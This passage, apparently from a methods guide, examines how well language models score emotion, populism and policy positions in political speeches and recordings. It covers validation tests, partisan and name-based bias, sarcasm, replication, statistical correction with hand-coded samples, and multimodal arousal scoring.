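But only three of the 12 speeches, all by Erdoğan, had a human grade above 0.5. A program that gave those three a 1 and all the others a 0 would have had a correlation of 0.98 with the human grades. GPT-5 could therefore have achieved its result just by recognising three very populist speeches. It also graded those three too low, at about 1.4 to 1.7 on average, where the coders gave 1.7 to 2.0.

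The one speech in the middle of the scale was by Đukanović. One coder gave it 0 and the other gave it 1, for an average of 0.5, and GPT-5 gave it 0 all five times. These grades don't show whether GPT-5 missed some mild populism or the second coder saw populism that wasn't there. The human coders' reliability doesn't settle the question either, because Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0 for the British and Montenegrin speeches. Nearly every grade was 0, and with so little variation, even coders who mostly agree cannot show that they are distinguishing one speech from another. With an alpha of 0, Spearman's formula would also require dividing by zero.

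Aroyehun had far more speeches but checked the classifier in a similar way. For each emotion, the study compared the scores with manual labels for the 25 speeches that scored highest and the 25 that scored lowest. It reports the AUC, which is the probability that a speech labelled as showing the emotion has a higher score than one labelled as not showing it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC ranged from 0.92 for disgust to 1.00 for anger, joy and hope.

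A rough calculation shows that a mediocre classifier could do very well on this test. Suppose that the scores and the true anger of the speeches both follow bell curves, and that the person labelling the speeches marks every one of above-average anger as angry. In a collection of 1.77 million speeches, the top 25 scores lie about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. Even if the scores correlated with true anger at only 0.3, about 92% of those 25 speeches would be angrier than average, about 92% of the bottom 25 would be calmer than average, and the AUC would be about 0.92. With a correlation of 0.5, the AUC would be about 0.99. Real emotion scores don't follow a bell curve, so the exact figures would differ.

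The study's conclusions also depend on speeches with scores between the extremes. Aroyehun reports, for example, that members of the majority party express less anger than other members, with a small regression coefficient of −0.035. The check at the extremes shows only that speeches with very high anger scores are angrier than those with very low ones. To learn whether the scores are accurate enough to detect such a small difference, a researcher could label 20 speeches from each tenth of the score range and measure how well the labels agree with the scores, both in the middle of the range and overall.

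### Convergence and discrimination

Coders who read the same transcript as a model may miss the same things, so a second method should have different weaknesses, which makes another language model a poor choice. On the survey answers about interest rates, the scales that Denney and DiGiuseppe built from GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B each correlated at about 0.94 with a scale from the older GPT-4o, but matched only 78% or 79% of the human judgments. The models' results were closer to one another than to the human judgments, perhaps because the models shared some errors.

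A confidential survey of the speakers is a much more independent check. In *Speech-Based Measurement of Polarization Using Text-as-Data*, Engström, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) compared speeches in the Swedish parliament with seven surveys of its members between 1998 and 2022. The surveys asked members to rate proposals on nuclear power, NATO, defence spending and refugees from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad). For each member and proposal, software found the three most relevant excerpts from the previous year's speeches. A language model then chose the answer that best fitted the excerpts, or "no opinion" if they did not address the proposal.

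The researchers averaged the answers by party, year and topic, which gave 212 averages to compare with the survey. The rank correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.87 for GPT-5-mini, but only 0.66 for a small Qwen3 model and 0.44 for a Mistral model. The two higher correlations are good evidence of convergence, because a survey answer and a speech have little in common except the politician's position.

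Engström and colleagues' figures don't support their other conclusion, that politicians take more extreme positions in speeches than in the survey. GPT-4.1's averages were higher than the survey's for all eight parties, by between 0.23 and 0.62 points. An upward shift makes opponents of a proposal look more extreme but its supporters look more moderate. If the speeches were more extreme, the parties would also be further apart, but the standard deviation between parties was slightly smaller in GPT-4.1's scores (0.98) than in the survey (1.10). It seems more likely that GPT-4.1 tends to score speeches as hostile to a proposal, perhaps because so much of parliamentary debate is criticism.

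GPT-4.1 was also better at ordering the parties on nuclear power than at tracking changes in how polarised they were. It put them in almost the same order as the survey did, but its polarisation results over time had a correlation of −0.04 with the survey's. For refugees, the correlation was 0.96. These correlations are uncertain because there were only seven surveys, but an analyst who wants to study trends needs to test separately whether the scores track change.

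Convergence alone cannot show that an anger score measures anger in particular. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several qualities by several methods and comparing all the correlations in one table. The smallest version has two emotions and two methods. In this invented example, two programs score the transcripts of 100 speeches, and people who watched the recordings rate the same speeches:

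| Score from the transcript | Correlation with viewers' anger ratings | Correlation with viewers' fear ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Program A, anger | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Program A, fear | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Program B, anger | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Program B, fear | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Program A passes both tests. Its anger scores follow the anger ratings and are only weakly related to the fear ratings, and its fear scores do the reverse. Program B passes the convergence test, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.61. If its makers published only those two numbers, it would look nearly as good as A. But its anger scores follow the fear ratings almost as closely as they follow the anger ratings, so both of its scores are probably measuring general negativity.

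The viewers' ratings have to pass the same test. If their anger and fear ratings correlated at 0.95, the analyst could not use them to show that a program distinguishes the two emotions. The analyst would need clearer instructions for the viewers, or a more varied set of speeches. Aroyehun reports that the classifier's scores for different negative emotions were only modestly correlated. This is encouraging, but random errors can also make scores differ, so the analyst needs a second method to show that the differences are real.

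### Predicting an outcome

A valid score should be related to other variables as theory predicts. Aroyehun compared emotion scores with legislative effectiveness, a measure of how far members of Congress get with the bills they sponsor. Members with higher scores for enthusiasm and pride were somewhat more effective, and those with higher anger scores were less effective. No other negative emotion had a clear negative association with effectiveness, which slightly supports distinguishing anger from the rest.

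This is still weak evidence that the classifier measures anger, because other qualities could predict the same outcome. If the classifier labels harsh criticism of a bill as anger, members who mostly attack other people's bills will score high even if they are calm. They may also get fewer of their own bills passed.

An experiment can rule out many explanations of this kind. In one of the studies that Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated, researchers randomly assigned about 1,500 Americans to a group meant to feel certain, a group meant to feel uncertain, or a control group, then asked them what would happen if the government did not raise its debt ceiling. All four models scored the uncertain group's answers higher for uncertainty than the certain group's, by 0.24 to 0.30 standard deviations. Because the assignment was random, differences in personality or political knowledge are unlikely to explain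 the gap. Researchers could test an anger score in the same way by asking speechwriters for a calm version and an angry version of the same argument.

### Equal accuracy for different groups and periods

A single accuracy figure can hide errors that distort a comparison. For *From Monarchy to Democracy*, Qorrasi, Pernelle and Grezka collected 2,000 Albanian political sentences, 1,000 from 1937–38 and 1,000 from 2024–25. The older sentences came from parliamentary records written in a northern dialect, before Albanian had a standard form. Three native speakers labelled every sentence as positive, negative or neutral and settled disagreements by majority or discussion. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash then labelled the same sentences without being given a definition of sentiment or historical background.

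GPT-5 mini was right about 75.4% of the older sentences and 79.5% of the newer ones. Gemini 3 Flash did almost equally well in both periods, but its mistakes were very different:

| Human label | Gemini 3 Flash correct, 1937–38 | Gemini 3 Flash correct, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 75% | 64% |
| Negative | 83% | 75% |
| Neutral | 70% | 93% |
| All sentences | 77% | 78% |

Gemini labelled 87 of the 288 neutral sentences from the 1930s as having sentiment, but only 24 of the 340 from the 2020s. It also missed more of the sentences with real sentiment in the newer set. The cause is uncertain, because the two sets differ in dialect and political system, and some of the newer sentences come from a news site. Whatever the cause, a historian who relied on these labels could easily conclude that Albanian politics had become calmer than it had.

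Errors can also differ between parties. In the Swedish study by Engström and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored the Social Democrats an average of 0.62 points above the survey, but the Sweden Democrats only 0.23 points above it. If both parties had given the same answers in the survey, their GPT-4.1 scores would have differed by about 0.4 points. Adding the same correction to every score would not remove this gap.

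Aroyehun found that women in Congress express more joy, enthusiasm, pride, fear and sadness than men, but part of this difference could come from the classifier. Its only input is the text, but men and women may phrase things differently, and it may score one style more accurately than the other. Fifty labelled speeches per emotion are too few to test whether it does.

### Which constructs have passed

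Text scores pass validity tests most clearly when they measure policy positions. Scores from the better models agree with those from experts, crowd workers and confidential surveys, at least when researchers average the scores over whole documents or parties.

It also does fairly well on sentiment towards a known target. Denney and DiGiuseppe compared the models' scores for tweets about US Supreme Court rulings, collected by Ornstein and colleagues, with the average of three experts' scores. When each model had six labelled examples to learn from, the correlation was 0.84 for Qwen3.8-27B, 0.82 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.74 for JEV. The answer options for JEV referred to sentiment "about the Court's decision", so this was close to a test of stance.

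The best models can tell a very populist speech from one with no populism, but 12 speeches are too few to establish more than that.

Scores for anger, fear, hope and the other discrete emotions have not yet been validated for whole speeches. Classifiers such as MoresPulse reproduce human labels for single sentences fairly well, and Licht and colleagues tested scores for fear of immigration against human comparisons of short statements. But none of these studies shows that a speech's anger score tracks human ratings across the middle of the scale, or that it tracks ratings of anger much better than ratings of fear.

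## What makes language models misjudge political speech?

Language models are prone to systematic errors when they score political speech, and averaging over many speeches does not remove them. These errors can arise because politicians often attack named opponents, and a model's training text contains many other people's opinions about those opponents.

### Confusing who attacks whom

*Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (Iakovlev, 2026) measures how members of the Hungarian, Italian and British parliaments talk about opposing parties. A language model lists the political actors mentioned in each speech and rates the speaker's attitude to each one from −5 (strong dislike) to +5 (strong liking). Iakovlev prompts the model to rate the speaker's feelings about the actors themselves and ignore the situation the actors are in.

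One of Iakovlev's examples is the sentence "the ruling party suffocates the opposition-governed cities," in which the speaker attacks the ruling party and probably sympathises with the opposition. Models older than GPT-4 frequently attributed the suffocating to the opposition, so they recorded hostility towards the wrong party. A general sentiment score would not reveal this mistake, because the sentence is negative under either reading.

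According to Iakovlev, leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had largely resolved this problem by 2026. The evidence is indirect, because Iakovlev checked how many references to political actors the models found and how well their ratings matched a human coder's, but did not count swapped targets separately. Correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.47 (Gemma 4 on British speeches) to 0.98 (MiniMax M2.7 on Italian ones). A model that often swapped targets could hardly have reached the higher correlations, but a correlation of 0.47 could reflect many kinds of error.

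Models can also overlook a target. GPT-4o mini, which scored the British speeches for the main analysis, missed 35% of the references that either it or the human coder had found in a test sample, while the human coder missed 20%. If the model tends to miss veiled attacks, its scores will understate hostility in Parliament.

### Scores that change with a name or a party

A direct way to test for political bias is to change the party label and leave every other word the same. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, did this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." They gave each statement to four models, first without a label and then with the label of each of four parties. The models classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

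Compared with no label, the Green label made a "positive" answer 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the centre-left Social Democrats' label made one 6.7 points more likely. The far-right Freedom Party's label made a "positive" answer 15.9 points less likely and a "negative" answer 17.2 points more likely.

Ten human coders had done the same task in an earlier experiment by Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer. The coders reacted to the Green and Freedom Party labels but not to those of the two centrist parties. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that labels influence language models more than they influence people. This conclusion is less certain than the existence of the bias, because the size of the effect depends on the statistical model. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between statements, the Green label adds 46 points for the language models and 22 for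 the human coders. The 13.9 points come from a simpler statistical model, and there is no comparable figure for the human coders.

Using the party label may not always be a mistake. "Modern and objective" is vague, and the party's name is evidence of what its politicians mean by it. The label is useful context if the scores are meant to measure the speaker's position, but it should make no difference if they are meant to measure what the words express. Either way, some of the difference in scores between parties will come from the labels, which is a problem for an analyst who uses the scores to compare parties.

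Language models can also label the same sentence differently depending on which politician it names. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles, in six languages. They chose sentences that made sense with any name, so a consistent model would have given each sentence the same label every time, but none of the seven models did. All of them tended to give more positive labels to left-wing and centrist politicians and more negative labels to those on the right or far right. The larger models were more accurate overall but had stronger biases.

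Classifiers can acquire political biases from their training labels. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) audited a Polish classifier that their laboratory had built to rate valence from 0 to 100. When given only politicians' names, the classifier scored those from the opposition Civic Coalition about 5.8 points higher than those from the governing United Right. The gap was 2.3 points in political sentences.

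The researchers then removed all texts naming these politicians from the training data and retrained the classifier. The gap between bare names fell to about 1.6 points, and the gap in political sentences to 0.8. Plisiecki and colleagues blame the human annotators, whose political views may have influenced their labels. The texts may also have contained more criticism of the government, and 22 names are too few to separate these explanations. The team suggests using word lists instead, which are ideologically neutral if they give no value to politicians' names. But word lists fail badly on sarcasm, as they did on the tweets about the Supreme Court.

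### Sarcasm and emotional intensity

Sarcasm is also hard for people, at least without context. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, had 33 people, most of them academics, rate 100 short texts on five-point scales. Seven language models rated the same texts, one of them with two different prompts. There were 25 texts for each of four qualities. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement that allows for chance:

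| Quality | Agreement among people | Agreement among models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The sentiment texts were easy to judge, such as one that began "I hate everything about this product." One sarcasm text, "You've really outdone yourself this time", could be sincere praise or a bitter complaint. In a speech, the previous sentence would usually show which was meant, so the low agreement on sarcasm may not apply to a model that receives the whole passage. Some models also barely varied their sarcasm ratings, which lowers alpha. Llama 3.1, for example, rated nearly every text about 4.

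The results for emotional intensity are more worrying for anyone scoring speeches. The models agreed with one another more than people did, but on average they rated the texts as less intense (3.19 compared with 3.44). An analyst who checked only the agreement between models would miss this shift. Its size varied by model: GPT-4 averaged 3.43, almost the same as the human raters, while GPT-3.5 averaged 3.00. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

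Sarcasm does the most damage when a model takes it literally, because the score then has the wrong sign. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026) lists misreading irony and satire as endorsement among the recurring failures of political text analysis, but does not measure how common this is. The error is unlikely to affect all speakers equally. If opposition politicians use more sarcasm than ministers, a model that takes it literally will rate the opposition as friendlier than it is.

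### Knowing what happened next

In September 1938, Neville Chamberlain returned from Munich and told a crowd that he believed the agreement with Hitler meant "peace for our time". A language model's training text includes both these words and decades of commentary on how wrong he was. If an analyst asks the model how hopeful the speech is, its score may be influenced by knowledge of the war that followed, which the crowd did not have.

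There seems to be no published test of how much this matters for famous speeches. The nearest evidence is the experiment with names, in which Elbouanani and colleagues found that models labelled sentences about politicians with similar reputations in similar ways. For example, the models' labels for sentences about Joe Biden and Kamala Harris followed almost the same pattern. Models therefore use what they learned about a person from their training text when they label a sentence.

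A model can recognise Chamberlain's speech from its wording, so removing his name would not help much. An analyst could ask the model to identify the speaker and date, and be suspicious of the score if the model succeeds. A better check is to have someone rewrite the speech with the same emotional content but a different country, treaty and phrasing. If the rewritten speech scores much higher for hope, the model's knowledge of history probably affected the original score.

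### How small errors become findings

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 sentences from each of two parties, and 200 of each party's sentences are angry. A model labels them all correctly except for 50 calm sentences from the second party, which it labels as angry because of that party's reputation. Although 97.5% of the labels are correct, the analyst finds anger in 20% of the first party's sentences and 25% of the second's. A standard significance test gives a p-value below 0.01, so the analyst would report a difference between the parties that does not exist.

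*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions of this kind. The researchers had 18 models label texts from 37 tasks in published social science, including stance, ideology and emotion, using at least five prompts per task. From these tasks they built 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and with each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

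| Model | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |

The false positive rate is the share of false positives among hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference. The rates of missed and reversed effects are shares of the hypotheses where the human labels did show one. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates, which gives equal weight to the two groups of hypotheses. Random labels would have had an overall risk of 52.6%. The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, is a rough measure of its size. Larger models missed and reversed far fewer effects than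 the smallest one but produced about as many false positives.

Even highly accurate models could lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, some models with an F1 score of 0.93 did so half the time. The risk was highest for results close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

That last finding also makes the headline figures look worse than they are. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, the study counts this as an error, although the two results are practically identical. Even when the researchers replaced the models with 1,000 human labels per task, the overall risk was about 20%, because a smaller sample can also miss an effect. So the 31% for the best models is not the share of published findings that are wrong. The false positives are harder to explain this way, since a sound test should produce them about 5% of the time.

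Baumann and colleagues also asked whether someone could deliberately get a false result by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination found a statistically significant one. This is partly because each task had at least 90 combinations. With 90 independent attempts and a 5% false positive rate, there is a 99% chance of at least one false positive. A reader who sees only the significant result can't know about the other attempts. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

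Honest researchers who try only one model face a milder version of the same problem, because their result can depend on which model they chose. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used eight models to relabel the news in a study of Russian economic news by Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal. The original study had found that good news was more likely than bad news to be attributed to officials. That finding held with labels from some models, including OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, but not with labels from several others.

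### When a model changes or disappears

A second team should be able to repeat an analysis and get the same scores. This can be impossible with closed models, which run only on a company's servers. The company may change a model without renaming it, or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-3 models that Ornstein and colleagues had used. Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling set out principles for handling this in *Replication for Language Models*, a 2024 working paper for political scientists.

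Results can vary even while a model stays available. Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran every prompt ten times at a temperature of 0, the least random setting. Llama's answers were almost perfectly consistent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's had an alpha of only 0.78. Bojić and colleagues had each model rate the texts on three consecutive days. The sentiment ratings barely changed, but GPT-4's sarcasm ratings agreed little from day to day.

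An analyst can avoid most of these problems by downloading an open-weight model and keeping a copy, though this doesn't remove any bias the model has. With a closed model, the analyst can at least request a dated version and save every answer, so that others can check the later steps.

### Hiding names, fixing prompts and using several models

One way to reduce any distortion from names and party labels is to remove them. Iakovlev told the model the country and year of each speech but withheld the speaker's name and party, because these could lead it to assume hostility towards opponents. Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the politicians in their sentences with invented people of the same gender, age and country. This removed most of the political bias and made the models slightly more accurate. Some differences remained, partly because the models rated sentences with women's names a little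 more positively and those with Russian or non-Western names more negatively.

Neutral labels such as "Party A" and "Minister B" avoid those cues too. The analyst has to use one label for each actor throughout, or the model will misidentify who is attacking whom. Hiding names is less effective when the content identifies the speaker, as in "my years as mayor of London". Scoring a sample of speeches with and without the names shows how much the names affect the scores.

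Analysts who decide on the model, prompt and settings before scoring the speeches can't choose whichever version gives the most interesting result. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices publicly, trying several combinations and reporting all the results. A finding that appears with only one model deserves little trust. But all seven models in the experiment with politicians' names favoured the left over the far right, so averaging their scores would have preserved the bias.

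### Correcting an average with hand-coded speeches

To remove a shared bias, the analyst needs human ratings. People don't have to rate every speech, because for any collection of speeches

average human score = average model score + average of (human score − model score)

The analyst can calculate the first term on the right from the model's scores for the whole collection. The second term is the average gap between people's scores and the model's, which the analyst can estimate from a random sample.

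In an invented example, a model scores anger from 1 to 9 in 2,000 speeches by government members and 2,000 by the opposition. Human coders rate a random 100 from each side.

| | Government | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Average model score, all 2,000 speeches | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Average human-minus-model gap, 100 speeches | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Corrected average | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The model scores the opposition as 1.4 points angrier, but the difference falls to 0.2 after correction. The analyst had to estimate the correction separately for each side, because pooling the two samples would have given a single correction of −0.5 for everyone and left the difference at 1.4.

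The correction also adds uncertainty, because another sample of 100 would give a slightly different gap. If the gaps on each side have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of each corrected average is 1.5 / √100, or 0.15. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.15² + 0.15²), or about 0.21. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with no difference.

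The analyst could also ignore the model and average the 100 human scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error would be 0.20, so using the model improves precision a little. A poor model would reduce precision. When human and model scores are equally spread out, the correction gives a more precise estimate than the human sample alone only if the two sets of scores correlate above 0.5.

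The sample has to be random. If coders rate only famous speeches, or only those that are hard for the model to score, the average gap in the sample may be very different from the average gap in the other speeches.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues extended this idea in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). Their method, design-based supervised learning, also works in regressions, for example when an analyst wants to know whether anger rises before elections. It allows the analyst to sample some speeches more heavily than others, provided that every speech has a known chance of selection above zero. Each speech *i* gets an adjusted score:

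adjusted score = *m*ᵢ + (*R*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ) · (*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the score predicted using the language model, *h*ᵢ is the human score and *π*ᵢ is the speech's chance of being hand-coded. *R*ᵢ is 1 if coders rated the speech and 0 otherwise. The analyst then uses the adjusted scores in the regression.

Suppose ten speeches each have a predicted score of 6, human coders would give each a 4, and the coders rate one of the ten at random. The nine unrated speeches keep their 6. The rated speech gets 6 + (4 − 6) / 0.1 = −14, because its error is counted once for each of the ten speeches. The ten adjusted scores average (9 × 6 − 14) / 10 = 4, the same as the coders' average would be if they rated every speech.

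In tests on 18 classification tasks, the method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. However, it reduces statistical power. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections brought false positives down towards the expected 5%, but in some settings raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone balanced the two errors better than any method that included the language models.

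The correction also treats the human scores as correct. If the coders saw party labels and rated Freedom Party statements too negatively, the corrected results would have the same bias, so researchers should hide names and parties from the coders as well.

The method does not help an analyst score a single speech. In the example, nine speeches still have the wrong score and the tenth has a score of −14 on a scale that starts at 1. Subtracting the average gap from a single score is not much better. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 1.5 from the parliamentary example, the result could easily be 3 points too high or too low. An analyst who needs to know how angry a particular speech is should ask several people to rate it.

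## Can models score emotion from video and voice?

In the transcript of the budget debate, "a great job of closing our hospitals" could be read as praise, but most people in the chamber would have heard the sarcasm. Many current language models accept audio and video as well as text, so an analyst can ask them for the same scores from the recording. They score emotion well when the speakers are actors in a studio, but much less well when they are politicians in a debate.

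### What the voice, face and body add

Agitated people tend to speak higher, louder and faster, so the voice is a good clue to arousal. It is a poorer clue to valence, because furious and jubilant speakers both shout. The face and body can help tell them apart. Cochrane and colleagues describe an experiment that paired faces with bodies expressing a different emotion, and people's judgments leaned heavily towards the body's emotion.

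Voice and words also interact. In another experiment they describe, researchers altered recordings to preserve only some features of the voice. Intonation conveyed some emotions regardless of the words, strengthened others, and conveyed still others only in combination with the words. Sarcasm often depends on such a combination, so a program that scores the words and the voice separately and averages the scores can miss it.

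Recordings of politicians contain more than the speaker. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026) describes this problem in the Canadian House of Commons, where members speak from their seats, often without facing the camera, while colleagues move about behind them and make noise. A member may also shout just to be heard.

### From a recording to a number

Older systems usually handle one channel. An acoustic program analyses the sound of a voice and ignores the meaning of the words. One example is emotion2vec, a neural network that gives a probability for each of eight categories, including angry, happy, sad and neutral. It has no output for arousal, so Dietrich (2026), in *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, calculates one:

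arousal = Σ *p*ₖ · *w*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability of category *k* and *w*ₖ is a fixed weight, such as 0.75 for angry, −0.30 for sad and 0 for neutral. If the program assigns a sentence probabilities of 60% for angry, 30% for neutral and 10% for sad, the sentence's arousal is 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.42. The weights come from a general model of feelings and from ratings of English words. Dietrich acknowledges that nobody has validated them for German political speech.

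Facial programs find the face in each frame, measure movements such as a lowered brow, and match the combination to an emotion. Like text classifiers, facial and voice programs can return only the categories they were trained on, and they often learn these categories from recordings of actors.

With a multimodal language model, the analyst can define the quality to be scored in words, as with a transcript. Software takes still frames from the video and splits up the audio, and the model converts both into a form it can process alongside the prompt. It then predicts a rating as its next token. Licht's prompt defined arousal and told the model to ignore background noise and movement. Some prompts also included three or five example clips with their human ratings. Licht used the probability-weighted score instead of the model's answer.

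Gemini models sample video at one frame per second by default, according to Google's *Video understanding* documentation, so they receive much less of a clip than a viewer does. A nine-second clip becomes about nine still pictures, and a half-second grimace can fall between two of them. Analysts can raise the frame rate.

Some newer Gemini models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, also have an "agentic" mode in which the model selects which frames, sound and transcript to load. This saves a lot of computation on long videos. But a model that loads only the transcript could still return a score for how angry the speaker sounded. For short clips, an analyst can avoid this by using the default mode.

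### Does an angry face mean an angry speaker?

In a 2019 review of research on facial movements, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues argued that these movements do not reliably show what a person feels. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but they often don't scowl. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. The way people express an emotion also varies by situation and culture. Voices are ambiguous too, since a speaker may be loud because of anger, enthusiasm or background noise.

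This is a strong objection to any program that claims to detect what a politician feels. It is weaker against a score that describes only the emotion people would perceive, as an anger score from a transcript does. Voters also judge from the performance alone, such as shouting or, in an example from Cochrane and colleagues, throwing a shoe.

Analysts can check a score for perceived anger against viewers' ratings without knowing what the speaker felt. But the viewers must resemble the audience being studied. If expressions differ between cultures, ratings by Canadian students may be a poor guide to how angry the speaker seemed to people in Budapest.

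### What a transcript leaves out

Cochrane and colleagues tested how much of this performance a transcript captures. They recorded every third Question Period, the session in which Canadian members of Parliament question ministers, from January 2015 to December 2017. They used random time points to select 1,020 sentence-long clips from the recordings. The average clip lasted just under nine seconds and contained 23 words.

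Three doctoral students watched the clips and three others read the official transcripts. Both groups had the same instructions and rated sentiment and arousal from 0 to 10. Licht later averaged the ratings of 627 clips in English and compared the two groups:

| | Sentiment | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the transcript ratings | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Reliability of the video ratings | 0.83 | 0.83 |
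| Correlation between transcript and video ratings | 0.71 | 0.12 |

Correcting for random disagreement among coders in both sets of ratings raises the correlation for arousal only to about 0.15, so that disagreement can't explain why the correlation is low. The readers agreed with one another, perhaps because they were rating the force of the wording, but their ratings were almost unrelated to how animated the speakers looked and sounded.

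So an "intensity" score based on transcripts describes the intensity of the wording, and its name should make that clear. A better text model would not solve the problem, because even one that perfectly reproduced the readers' average ratings would correlate with the viewers' ratings at only 0.12. The problem also affects scores for anger or joy to the extent that they are meant to reflect how strongly a speaker shows the emotion.

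The correlation might be higher for whole speeches, which give readers more information than a single sentence. Most of the clips also had moderate arousal, and a narrow range tends to lower correlations, so a comparison that included both shouted and whispered speeches might find a higher one.

### Actors in a studio and politicians in a debate

Licht tested whether multimodal models could recover the emotional information lost in the transcripts. The first test used RAVDESS, a collection of studio recordings. Its speech section has 1,248 clips in which 24 actors say "Kids are talking by the door" or "Dogs are sitting by the door", either neutrally or with an emotion such as anger or sadness. Ten people rated the emotional intensity of each clip from 1 to 5. The second test used the Canadian clips, with the video coders' arousal ratings as the benchmark. Licht set aside some clips from both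 collections for examples and future work, and tested the models on 624 acted and 314 parliamentary clips.

The table shows each model's highest correlation with the average human ratings, whatever the number of examples in the prompt and whether or not the model reasoned before answering:

| Model | Acted clips | Parliamentary clips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.43 |
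| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni, 7 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni, 3 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| TowerVideo, 9 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| TowerVideo, 2 billion parameters | 0.33 | 0.14 |

On studio recordings, the best models came close to human raters. Qwen 3 Omni Thinking's correlation of 0.715 rises to 0.83 after correction for noise in the benchmark. The comparable human figure is 0.86, the square root of the human ratings' reliability of 0.74, so the model did almost as well as the average of ten people. Licht concludes that the model exceeded the human ratings' reliability, but this compares 0.83 with the reliability itself instead of its square root.

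The best result in parliament, 0.456 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rises only to 0.50 after the same correction. The average of the three coders would correlate with the true value at about 0.91 and a single coder at roughly 0.8, so one careful coder would be much more accurate than any of these models.

Average error would have been misleading. The 2-billion-parameter TowerVideo had the smallest average error on the parliamentary clips, just under 1 point on a scale from 1 to 9, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with the human ones. Most speeches have moderate arousal, so a model that gives nearly everything a middling score will seldom be far off, even though its scores don't distinguish animated speeches from subdued ones.

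In the parliamentary recordings, the models' performance also varied with the speaker's gender and age. The leading models agreed less with human ratings of women than of men, although they had done about equally well with both in the studio recordings. Nearly all of them also did better with some age groups than with others. An analyst who used them to compare the arousal of male and female politicians would be relying on scores of unequal quality.

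### Removing the noise, or the video

Reducing heckling and background movement, which had seemed a likely cause of the drop in parliament, hardly changed the results. Licht took 150 of the clips, filtered the sound to bring out the speaker's voice, and turned everything in the picture except the speaker's body white. Without examples, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's correlation went from 0.45 to 0.47 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's went from 0.49 to 0.48. With three examples, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's fell from 0.49 to 0.45. Cleaning up the recordings is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Camera angles may matter, or real politicians may express arousal more subtly than actors do.

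Licht also had models rate sentiment, once from video and once from transcripts, and compared each set of scores with human ratings based on the same medium. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.869 for transcripts and 0.599 for video. The human ratings of video were noisier, but correcting for that raises the video correlation only to 0.66.

People who read only the transcripts also seem to have matched the video coders' sentiment ratings more closely than the Gemini models did with the video. The readers' ratings correlated with the coders' at 0.71, though on a larger set of clips that included the test clips. For sentiment, an analyst should normally give the model a transcript.

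### A correct average from poor scores

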